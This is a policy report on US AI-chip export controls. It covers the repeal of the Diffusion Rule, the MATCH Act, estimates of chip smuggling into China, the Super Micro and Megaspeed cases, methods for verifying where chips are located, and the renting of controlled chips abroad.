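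Trusted data-centre companies from the top tier could build beyond the national limits if they kept at least 75 per cent of their AI computing in top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. A company with 1 million H100s, for example, could have placed up to 70,000 in India. The aims were to make smuggling through third countries harder and to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and countries close to it.

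The tiers offended governments that considered themselves allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, so the rule split a single market in which companies are supposed to be free to build a data centre anywhere. Poland, a NATO member, was in the same tier as countries with no American security guarantee. American chip and cloud companies objected that the limits would drive customers in the middle tier to Chinese suppliers. That argument was stronger about the future than about 2025, when Huawei could not make enough AI chips even for China.

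The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Morrison Foerster links the decision to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS promised a replacement but did not settle its general shape, and the old rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months. Lawyers could not be sure which parts still applied, because the rule had written some earlier BIS guidance into law.

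The formal repeal in November 2026 removed most of the rule but kept one licence exception, for manufacturing advanced computing equipment. It also restored the earlier licence requirements for countries the United States regards as security or proliferation risks. The new requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries excludes qualifying customers with an American headquarters or parent, as long as the exporter reports the sales. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia on easier terms than a Malaysian company can.

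The administration negotiated with individual governments, especially in the Gulf, rather than replacing the tiers with another single system. In November 2025, for example, it approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each for two state-backed companies, one in Saudi Arabia and one in the United Arab Emirates. Bilateral deals let Washington ask each buyer for something different, such as investment in the United States or limits on dealings with Huawei. But countries without a deal cannot look up how many chips they may buy, which the Diffusion Rule would have let them do.

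In December 2025, the State Department added a looser grouping called Pax Silica. Its declaration commits members to cooperate on the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres, and to protect sensitive technology. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign, while the Netherlands attended the opening meeting without signing. Pax Silica has no common list of controlled goods and no penalty for a member that sells. It may build trust, which matters in the middle row of the game, but it does little to change what a government gains by selling when others don't.

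### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties concluded that persuasion was no longer working. In April 2026 they introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The bill would give allied supplier countries 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies.

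The House version soon became more patient. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the bill's sponsor offered in committee that month, sets out this sequence:

1. Within 90 days, officials list the "key chokepoint" machines and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. In choosing the machines, they assess whether China or another country of concern can already make comparable ones in large numbers.
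2. Diplomats meanwhile ask allies to control those machines for the whole of China, to presume denial for anything going to the listed factories, and to require a licence for servicing there. They report to Congress after 120 days.
3. After 240 days, officials either certify that every allied supplier has complied or name those that have not. The Commerce Secretary can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking verifiable steps.
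4. The United States then applies its own controls to exports from the countries named.

An ally that aligns later can have the American controls lifted. If it then weakens its rules or grants licences too freely, the controls return within 60 days. The act expires after five years.

This text would extend American authority to foreign equipment with any controlled American content, and to equipment containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with American technology. A Japanese etching machine with no American parts could need an American licence because its small controller chip came from a Taiwanese foundry that uses American tools. The text also allows indirect control, by restricting what foreign toolmakers may do with essential American components. This could work well against ASML, whose subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California for DUV machines.

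The longer deadline would give Chinese buyers more time to stockpile. At the rate of sales to China that ASML expects for 2026, the extra 90 days would be worth almost €2 billion in machines and services. Under the House text, the Secretary can extend the deadline only after reporting what officials have done to prevent stockpiling.

#### What a servicing ban would do

China has already stockpiled machines, so the ban on servicing may matter more than the ban on sales. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all the affected tools could stop working within a year. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' plants to calibrate machines and replace worn parts.

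ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop so quickly. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese, and foundries could hire them at higher pay after their employers left. Parts would be harder to replace. DUV machines, for example, use up their lasers, which come from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. It is uncertain whether both would have to stop deliveries, and a Chinese supplier, Beijing RSLaser, might fill some of the gap. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level advanced chips require, though China could not make enough of them to replace every foreign machine at once. A servicing ban would therefore probably hurt most in lithography, and only if it covered parts as well as visits by engineers.

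ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, IO+ reports. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be almost €5 billion, several times the $1 billion to $1.5 billion usually cited for ASML's service income from China. The higher figure presumably includes lost sales of new machines, which customers would not buy if nobody could maintain them.

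#### The case for compulsion and the case against it

Supporters stress fairness as well as security. American toolmakers have given up business in China that Dutch and Japanese companies still do, and ChinaTalk says servicing machines there can bring in as much as a quarter of a company's income. *STATEMENT*, from the Vandenberg Coalition, an American foreign policy group, calls the bill a way to level the playing field. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that ASML will lose the Chinese market anyway, because Beijing will use the company's machines to build an industry that pushes it out. Andy Kim, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors in the Senate, says controlling chips is not enough if China gains the means to make them, according to Manufacturing Dive.

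Congress also wants to limit the president's power to relax the controls. BIS can loosen its rules whenever an administration chooses, as it did for the H200 in January 2026, but a statute would keep chipmaking tools out of any deal with Beijing. ChinaTalk points out that this could help American negotiators, who could say they had no power to lift the controls.

The Dutch government accepts that some sales to China are dangerous, but it objects to the United States deciding which ones to block. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The government prefers voluntary cooperation and case-by-case licensing to a blanket ban. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the US bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm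 jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a Chinese state media article that collects European criticism of the bill.

The European Union has taken the same position. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". Two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, complain of a double standard, because Washington would forbid ASML's sales while Nvidia sells AI chips to China with official permission. The complaint is fair as a description of American policy in 2026, though supporters of the bill can reply that many of them want to stop those chip sales too.

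Japan has as much reason to worry as the Netherlands. The bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Like the Netherlands, Japan licenses advanced tools under its own law and lets its companies service machines already in China. Japan has more to fear from American competitors than the Netherlands does if only some suppliers have to leave China, so a rule that binds everyone equally would harm it less than one that exempts American firms.

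The fear of a rupture with allies has some precedent. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk argues that the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the allies have had years of negotiations and warning this time and have tolerated American jurisdiction when it helps stop the smuggling of banned tools. It adds that European governments regarded the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, whereas the MATCH Act threatens the sales of particular companies.

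But the pipeline dispute was also about whether the United States would carry out its threat, and that doubt remains. In theory, Washington could fine ASML, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. Intel, Micron and TSMC all need ASML's machines, so cutting it off would soon damage the American chip industry too. That threat therefore works best if it never has to be carried out, and the Dutch government may reasonably guess that Washington would settle for less than full alignment.

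#### The state of the bill in December 2026

The sponsors attached the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A similar attempt failed in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, got an AI chip measure removed. Support grew in late 2026 as lawmakers investigated whether Nvidia's chips had reached China through a customer in Singapore. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures in early December.

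The Dutch lobbied until the last moment. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met the US Commerce Secretary and members of Congress in June, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). On 3 December the Dutch lower house took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS om ASML te ontzien bij exportbeperkin* (2026), and the cabinet announced its own letter the next day. Sjoerdsma then arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had given the Dutch some hope by saying that the bill was too broad and might slip to 2027.

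Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the final House version, published on 8 December, still includes the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told them that the sponsors had softened the act, but that he believed it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that China can now buy. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on course to pass the package within days. Neither chamber had voted on the final text by then.

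## Smuggling and how it can be detected

Supplier countries can lose track of the chips they sell even if they agree on every export rule. A server builder may legally ship AI chips to a company in Malaysia, and that company or a later buyer may send them on to China. Moving legally exported chips to a buyer or country that the rules do not allow is called diversion.

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he saw no evidence of chip smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Few people now deny that smuggling happens, but people disagree about how much there is and who should have noticed.

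### Who sells the chips and who answers for them

An AI chip can change hands several times before anyone uses it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the usual routes. Some customers buy directly from the designer, such as Nvidia, and others from companies that build the chips into servers, such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. The rest buy through distributors and resellers. The few large distributors rarely deal with the final customer and instead supply resellers, most of which are small firms scattered around the world. The chips end up in a data centre, whose operator may own the servers or only rent out space and electricity to their owner.

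Suppose a reseller in Thailand buys 500 servers from a distributor and sends them to Shenzhen without a licence. The reseller has broken American law, although it is a Thai company selling goods it owns, because US export rules apply to the goods wherever they go. BIS can fine it without a trial. To put the people responsible on trial, the Justice Department has to indict them and then get another country to hand them over.

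BIS can fine a company that directly ships a chip to China, even by mistake. But an upstream company such as Nvidia or the server builder is generally liable for what a reseller does later only if it had "knowledge" of the plan. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that the plan exists. Officials can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids finding out.

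Under BIS guidance, a seller must ask questions when it sees a "red flag", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business or a configuration that would not work at the stated location. The seller may not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

The standard still gives sellers a reason not to ask questions. An answer might force the company to refuse a large order, while a prosecutor who wants to punish it for not asking has to prove what somebody knew or avoided knowing. In most of the cases that *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for and still received them. Under BIS guidance, such an order is a red flag.

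### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total computing power at the time. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered the country, so it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

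Epoch AI used two models to estimate how many chips are smuggled into China, one based on diverted chips and the other on resold chips. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion model starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI excluded attempts known to have failed, which left cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

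The resale model is based on the grey market inside China. Selling these chips is legal there, so sellers advertise and reporters can count them. In the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which it estimated at about 200 to 12,000. It then raised the total to include buyers who import chips directly, assuming that about 82 per cent of the trade goes through sellers. For example, if 75 sellers sold 2,000 chips each, they would sell 150,000 a year, and the whole trade would be about 183,000. The full model gave a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

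Epoch AI combined the two models by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion model. Averaging narrows the range most when the models' errors are independent. Both models rely on some of the same press reports, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

#### Why the range is so wide

A simplified version of the diversion model shows where most of the uncertainty comes from:

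smuggled total = alleged quantity × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Take the 282,000 H100e in the allegations and assume that 60 per cent of it arrived, which is about 169,000.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 210,000 |
| 25% | about 680,000 |
| 10% | about 1.7 million |

The assumption about arrival affects the totals much less. Raising it from 60 to 90 per cent would increase each total by half, whereas moving from the top row to the bottom one multiplies the total by eight.

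Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range is 10 to 80 per cent, although a note in the same report gives 10 to 60. Epoch AI chose a middle value of about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it uses detection rates of 25 and 33 per cent. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable but does not narrow the range much.

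The total also depends heavily on the alleged schemes involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, which account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e. The middle row assumes that 60 per cent arrived and 25 per cent were detected, so each alleged H100e adds 2.4 to the total. If the 111,000 H100e that Epoch AI attributes to Megaspeed never went to China, that row would fall from about 680,000 to 410,000. Big schemes are probably also easier to find than small ones. If investigators have already found most of the big ones, scaling them up fourfold exaggerates the total.

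#### Other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also published a comparable estimate of smuggling for 2024, which ChinaTalk extended to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
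| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips because Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips were more powerful. It assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia B200s and B300s, then the newest generation, while ChinaTalk assumed that more were H100s.

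The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and their usual sales from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller sells, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

Customs records are a more independent check. A September 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have a reason to mislead Malaysian customs but much less reason to mislead Chinese customs. At the value per chip in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. However, two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons. For instance, China may record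 a server as an import from Malaysia because it was built there, while Malaysia records it as an export to the country it was shipped to first.

Some newer claims would raise the estimates. Grunewald cites a report in *The Information*, a technology news site, that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report relies on two people who know the executive, and it is unclear how many of these chips are already included in the other counts.

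### The Super Micro case

The largest smuggling prosecution so far began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California server maker: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and outside broker Ting-Wei Sun. On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced the new charges and linked the scheme to Megaspeed for the first time.

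Prosecutors allege that the group diverted more than $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. According to the indictment, as summarised in Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), the defendants used a pass-through company to hide the real customers and staged dummy equipment for inspections after the actual servers had gone to China. Liaw also allegedly pressed Super Micro's compliance staff to hurry when they raised concerns about suspicious purchases. If that is true, the company's red-flag system detected the problem but did not stop a sale that somebody senior wanted.

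The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to the pass-through company, but prosecutors have not traced all of them to China. Epoch AI notes that the March indictment made a specific claim about only $510 million worth, which it said reached China in April and May 2025. It also said that the company could not have stored or used so many servers, and that most of them went on to China through brokers. Epoch AI therefore modelled the diverted amount as between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

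One of the four defendants, Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and the Justice Department describes Chang and Shao as fugitives. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Shao faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. The company blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025, according to *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (The Straits Times, 2026).

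The Justice Department also says that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). This is relevant to whether controls can keep advanced computing from China's armed forces, though it is not evidence that the chips went into weapons.

Taiwan opened its own case in August 2026, indicting nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. The nine reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees.

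A simple check on electricity might have raised suspicion earlier. Grunewald writes that the servers reportedly went to a firm in Bangkok and would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. A seller can ask where a customer plans to power that many servers without inspecting the shipment.

### Megaspeed and the missing chips

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and its customers have included the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Such rentals were generally legal before the November 2026 rule. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025.

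In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. It catalogued about 86,000 chips, which left 50,000 unaccounted for. Grunewald adds that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but that two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

Missing chips may be sitting in a warehouse, rather than smuggled, while their owner waits for electricity or building space. But leaving tens of thousands of expensive chips idle would be costly for a rental business. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it gave no number. Huang has said the company "counted every one". Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

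The US Commerce Department has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In the December indictment, prosecutors accuse the company of helping to divert Nvidia technology to China while presenting itself as a legitimate cloud company. They allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, and no court has tested the claim against it.

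The new allegation also complicates the smuggling estimates. In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the pass-through company in the Super Micro case as separate, with different suppliers. If some of the servers in the Super Micro case were for Megaspeed, the database may have counted them twice.

#### Nvidia's account

Huang (2026) defended Nvidia in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate committee five days before the new indictment. He said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought "was diverting or would divert chips to China", that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so, and that Nvidia would continue to investigate.

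Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang told the senators that inspections of Megaspeed's data centres had prompted the decision, because the company had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff examine "some of the boxes". Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of misleading investors and the public with his earlier statements about smuggling. He replied that he had not lied.

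Huang's defence closely follows the legal standard, under which Nvidia is generally not responsible if it did not know that a customer would divert chips. But sincere belief may not be enough if employees ignored obvious warnings, so investigators will want to know what Nvidia's staff saw before June 2025 and what they did about it. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in early December that the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Nvidia delayed its quarterly financial report while it examined possible export-control violations.

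### Inspections, audits and customer checks

Investigators usually learn about smuggling after the chips have gone. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that could reveal it sooner and that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. The table gives their ratings for seven.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Smugglers can forge papers |
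| Enhanced checks on customers | Medium | They stop at the sale |
| Comparing the stated use with the customer's business | Low | A plausible business can still divert chips |
| Inspection in person | High | Expensive, and staged equipment can fool inspectors |
| Inspection by video | Medium | The owner can stage or fake the picture |
| Demanding the return of randomly chosen chips | High | Needs a register of who owns each chip |
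| Timing a chip's replies to a signal | High | Works only when the chip is running and connected |

These are the judgements of two researchers, and nobody has yet tried the last two methods on a large scale for export control.

Customer checks are the only method in the table that can prevent a bad sale. Exporters already collect documents to confirm that a buyer is not a front for a forbidden company. A stronger check would also search corporate records for hidden owners and shared directors. This would have a good chance of catching a shell company recently set up by someone already on the Entity List, but would be less effective against an established company with real customers that starts diverting chips a year after its first order.

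An inspection can establish whether chips are where they should be without checking all of them. If an inspector picks serial numbers at random from the full list of chips sold and the owner has to produce each one, a small sample is enough to reveal a large loss. In the Megaspeed audit, about 37 per cent of the imported chips were missing. The chance that seven chips picked at random would all have been present is 0.63 to the power of 7, or about 4 per cent. Finding a loss of 1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 chips, which is still manageable.

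The harder problems are getting a list of the chips in a building and recognising a real chip. BIS knows what exporters reported shipping, but its ordinary record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep a current inventory, although data centres with a special trusted status must do so. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that inspectors saw non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works and verifying a powered-on chip's identity using the secret key stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

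Video inspections save travel but make deception easier, and AI-generated video has increased the risk. An inspector can respond with unpredictable requests, such as asking an employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

Under a return scheme, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, so inspectors would not have to travel to them. An owner whose chips are in China would struggle to get them back in time. This would disrupt data centres less than it sounds, since operators replace faulty chips anyway. At one American supercomputing centre, about 0.45 per cent of the A100s and H100s needed physical replacement each year. The burden on the government might be greater, because embassies would need secure storage and staff who can tell a genuine chip from a relabelled one.

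Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which concentrated on inspecting declared facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to draw on much broader information about each country. A chip inspector who visits only the data centres on a customer's list could make a similar mistake. Electricity use, customs data, grey-market advertisements and tips from employees can point to places not on any list, and Chinese financing documents may too. According to filings that Grunewald cites, the AI developer Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though the company disputes this.

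### Timing a signal

A location check based on delay works because nothing travels faster than light. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so

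maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. If the landmark is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is across the strait in Malaysia, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, because a reply from Guangzhou, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

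The method gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark. Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delay. A chip in Jakarta is only about 900 kilometres from Singapore, but its reply might easily take more than 10 milliseconds, so an honest owner there could fail the test. The time limit also depends on where the landmark is. The southern tip of China's Yunnan province is about 830 kilometres from Bangkok, so a landmark in Bangkok would need a reply within about 8 milliseconds to rule out Yunnan as the chip's location. A useful system therefore needs many landmarks close to the data centres it checks.

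Smugglers can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look further away and should prompt an inspection. Making a chip look closer is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private connections could do it, especially if the checker assumes ordinary internet speeds rather than the physical limit. An attacker could also take over a landmark server. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, a computer near the landmark could answer in the chip's place.

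The method's largest gap is that it cannot detect shipments diverted before installation, as the servers in the Super Micro case allegedly were, because a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond. Requiring each chip to report from its declared address within a few weeks of delivery would still help, because a missing report would be a warning sign.

Verifying the location of chips would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware (the low-level software inside the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Even the upper figure is half of 1 per cent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Researchers have already built a crude version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Huang testified that the company had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling.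 But Nvidia has presented its location software as optional, and a smuggler is unlikely to opt in unless it is a condition of the sale.

### Who would do the checking

BIS lacks the means to inspect data centres routinely. In the 2024 fiscal year it had a budget of $191 million and fewer than 600 staff to cover every dual-use product the United States controls, from chips to chemicals. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which is less than a fifth of the value of the servers in a single smuggling case. Avellar and Grunewald say that even this budget would not be enough, and they also blame outdated technology.

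BIS therefore depends on companies to check their own customers, and Nvidia has promised to do more. Huang told the Senate that the company had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on national security and export controls. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

A seller that audits its own customers has a conflict of interest, because its findings may cost it sales and expose it to prosecution. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia says it found the missing chips, but the public has no serial numbers or independent count to confirm this. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors, which it does not do now. Auditors paid by the exporter might also be reluctant to disappoint a client, as financial auditors sometimes are, but BIS could withdraw their accreditation if they missed something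 obvious.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. In November negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not passed the Act by 9 December.

The committee's text would give the Commerce Secretary one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on controlled chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The Secretary could choose a signal from the chip, periodic audits at the customer's site, or another option. The requirement could therefore range from timed replies from every chip under a strict administration to paperwork under a lenient one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic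 Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposes the bill. In March it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Still, a working prototype exists, so it is hard to argue that a basic version is impossible. The association's word "untested" is fair for a version that resists a determined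 government.

Industry and Chinese officials also object on grounds of security and trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In August it argued that secret access or a remote off switch would create a weakness for hackers to exploit and would damage confidence in American technology. The concern has some basis, even though the Chinese government has an interest in steering buyers towards Huawei and Nvidia in avoiding regulation. Any new function that accepts outside messages adds code that may contain mistakes, and a bank or a foreign ministry may not want an American company to know where its servers are.

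A chip that only signs a number and sends it back to verify its location does not have to reveal its owner's data or obey a command to stop, so supporters of location checks can say that they are not asking for an off switch. But a smuggler can ignore the request, and the chip will keep working. If Congress wants the check to do more than expose the smuggler, either someone has to punish the owner, for example by refusing further sales, or the chip has to stop working when it fails to prove where it is. Refusing sales does little to a front company that never planned to order again, and a chip that shuts itself down would have the off switch that customers fear.

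## Renting controlled chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over a network from its offices in China without breaking American law.

### Why renting was not an export

Export rules apply when goods, software or technology move. They cover shipping a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia, but until November 2026 such a shipment did not normally need a licence. If a customer in Hangzhou later logs in to use the chip, that does not count as exporting it, because the chip stays in Malaysia.

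BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the export regulations did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. It took a similar view of software, which foreigners could use on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

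This line made sense in 2009, when most cloud customers rented a few servers to run a website. It became a problem when AI developers began training models on thousands of chips in one building, because a customer renting those chips needs only the trained model. A 70-gigabyte model takes about nine minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Training data can be much larger, but it is also easy to move. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to use about 300 Nvidia servers their employer had rented there.

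The law did restrict who could own the chips. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS began in November 2023 to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the chips were to be installed. Alibaba therefore needed a licence to buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but not to rent H100s that a Singaporean company had bought for another data centre there.

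Renting chips can be close to owning them. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, which would give Alibaba much of what an owner has.

### How much Chinese companies rented

No government kept a register of these rentals, so estimates are rough. In November 2026 Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together accounted for "almost half" of China's AI computing power.

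A figure for rentals alone takes some guesswork. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e was about a third of China's total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 2 million. If that total leaves out rented chips, and "almost half" means 45 per cent, then

(660,000 + rented) ÷ (2,000,000 + rented) = 0.45

and the rented amount is about 440,000 H100e. At 49 per cent it would be about 630,000. The two estimates are almost a year apart, and the smuggling figure could be off by a factor of two in either direction, so this supports little more than "several hundred thousand".

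The size of single contracts makes that scale believable. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia's auditors did find at Megaspeed are more than twice the 40,000 or so H200s Grunewald thinks had entered mainland China under the new export licences by November 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Tencent had contracted for most of some 15,000 Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation, through the Japanese company Datasection. Japan is a close US ally with its own chip controls, so the rental trade was not confined to countries with weak enforcement.

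### Earlier attempts to close the gap

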